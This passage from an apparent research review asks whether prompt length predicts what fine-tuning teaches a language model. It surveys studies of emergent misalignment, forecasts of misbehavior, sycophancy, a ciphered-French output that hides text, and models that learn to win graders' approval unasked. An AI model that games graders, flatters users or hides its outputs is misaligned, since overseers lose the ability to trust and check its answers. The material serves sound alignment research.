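An older approach is to give a model labeled examples in which two features of the text, such as sentiment and topic, predict the label equally well, then check which feature the model uses to label new texts. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that changing the prompt could often make a model use the other feature, but that this was harder when the model had a strong bias toward the first. Fine-tuning the same models on the same ambiguous examples would show whether they also favor the same features after training.

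### The same facts in context and in weights

A model can also generalize differently from the same information depending on whether it is given in a prompt or through fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about invented people and things, either as text in its context or as fine-tuning data. In one dataset, some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions. For example, "Daphne Barrington" was followed by the title of a film she directed. The researchers tested the model by giving it the description and asking for the name.

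With the dataset in its context, the model answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, because it always preferred names that had come after descriptions in training, even when they were wrong. A model can fit the facts about these celebrities either by using each fact in both directions or by reproducing it only in the order given. This model did the first when it read the facts in context and the second after it was fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning therefore does not always select the generalization that a prompt elicits.

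The contrast was smaller in other tests. When the facts belonged to a large system of invented animals and objects, the fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversed questions, perhaps because other facts in the system supported the answers. Having the training data in context helped very little with categories that the data gave only one fact about. The team also largely removed the disadvantage of fine-tuning by having a model write out inferences from the training data and adding them to the data. Fine-tuning then often did better than in-context learning.

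These prompts contained whole datasets or large parts of them, so the experiment doesn't compare short prompts with long ones. It also used only one model, which is now old. But it shows that the form of the training data, which prompt length doesn't measure, can determine what a model learns from fine-tuning.

### Behaviors that only one method reaches

Some behaviors are easy to train but hard to prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that their prompts could not elicit. Models with safety training refused to write hate speech, and a model with only pretraining did not reliably flatter users on request. Because the prompts failed to elicit these traits, they were also poor inoculations. The team then trained a small adapter to produce each trait, kept it frozen in place during the main training, and removed it afterwards, which suppressed the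 traits much better. A wider search might still have found prompts that worked, since refusal is a trained habit and does not mean that the model cannot write hate speech.

The team's third example fits the argument better, because the behavior was hard both to prompt and to train. They trained a model to answer in French encoded with a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight, and so on. The rule takes one sentence to state, but the model lacked the ability to follow it when prompted. In training, the quality of the decoded French was near zero after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000, and above 0.20 only after 50,000.

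Answering in Greek should take a prompt of only a few words, but in the experiment by Kane's team it needed a larger weight change than expressing distress did. Other behaviors may be impossible to produce with any prompt, such as the mixture of two coins that Genewein's team studied.

### Learning rate, layers and training order

One objection to the argument is that the result of fine-tuning depends on training details that prompt length does not capture, but the learning rate matters less than one might expect. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and compared how often they gave unsafe answers on the training topic and on other topics. They converted each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the results for all five models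 lay close to a single straight line for each pair of topics. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread to other topics mainly by making the model learn less of the training behavior.

Changing which layers could learn did change the slope of the line. When the team trained only the first three layers on medical advice, each one-point rise on medical questions came with a 0.63-point rise on do-it-yourself questions. When they trained only the last three layers, the rise was 0.37 points. The starting model and training data were the same, so the shortest prompt for each behavior was also the same, and prompt length could not have predicted the difference. For excessive flattery, the choice of layers made little difference.

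The order of training also matters. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) finds that when a model is first fine-tuned without a system prompt, what it learns in a second round under other prompts spreads more widely. Earlier training can also change prompt lengths, since instruction tuning seems to lower the task priors of unwelcome behaviors and post-training shortens the programs that many tasks need. Anyone using prompt lengths to predict the next round of training should therefore measure them on the model just before that round.

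### Forecasts made before training

Several studies from 2026 try to predict the results of fine-tuning from the model before fine-tuning, the data or both. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior. The task is to forecast whether training a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase a given misbehavior.

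The model's rate of misbehavior before training was a poor predictor on its own, with an AUROC of 0.410, which is worse than guessing. This may be partly because a model that often misbehaves before training has less room to get worse. A forecaster that combined this rate with three other signals reached 0.801. It relied mostly on an AI system's judgment of how strongly and broadly the training data encouraged misbehavior. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or misbehavior. In Bayesian terms, the evidence in the data usually outweighed differences in the priors. However, the rate before training measures what the model does by default, and a behavior can be rare by default but easy to prompt.

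Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, came closer to imitating a prompt. They averaged a model's activations over the training data and added the average to its activations while it answered test questions. The datasets were meant to instill a liking for something they never openly mentioned. For Qwen3-14B, the share of answers that named each target as a favorite was:

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
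|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions were close for the first two targets, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. The team tried a range of strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, so the close predictions are weaker evidence for the method than they seem.

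Internal activations were better at predicting where misbehavior would spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 user prompts is from the training data. In all twelve settings tested, the trained model's answers tended to be more misaligned when the prompt was closer to that data. Zhang and colleagues found that activations from before the narrow training accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. How the pretrained model represents a question therefore influences what fine-tuning does to the answer, as the first step of the argument would suggest.

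None of these forecasts uses the length of a prompt. A direct test would need many pairs of behaviors that fit the same training data equally well. For each pair, researchers would search equally hard for the shortest prompt that produces each behavior, then fine-tune the model on the shared data and see which behavior it shows on new inputs. Picking the behavior with the shorter prompt would have to predict the results better than simple alternatives, such as always picking the behavior that the model already shows more often by default.

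### Available behaviors and goals

Even if we could reliably forecast a model's behavior, we still wouldn't know its goals. Almost any chat model can write a villain's speech on request, because its training data contains many of them. A short prompt shows that the model can produce such a behavior, but a goal would also guide the model when nobody had asked it to pursue that goal, and in situations where achieving the goal required different actions.

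A behavior can be easy to prompt even if the model rarely shows it by default. Both before and after inoculation, one sentence in the prompt is enough to make GPT-4.1 misbehave, but it very rarely misbehaves without such a sentence.

The difference matters most for behaviors like giving whatever answers graders will approve. A model that does this when told to is following an instruction, but a fine-tuned model that does it unasked might have learned either to seek approval or just to agree, which looks similar on the training questions. To find out which it learned, evaluators have to leave the request for approval out of the prompt and test the model in new situations where winning approval requires something other than agreement.
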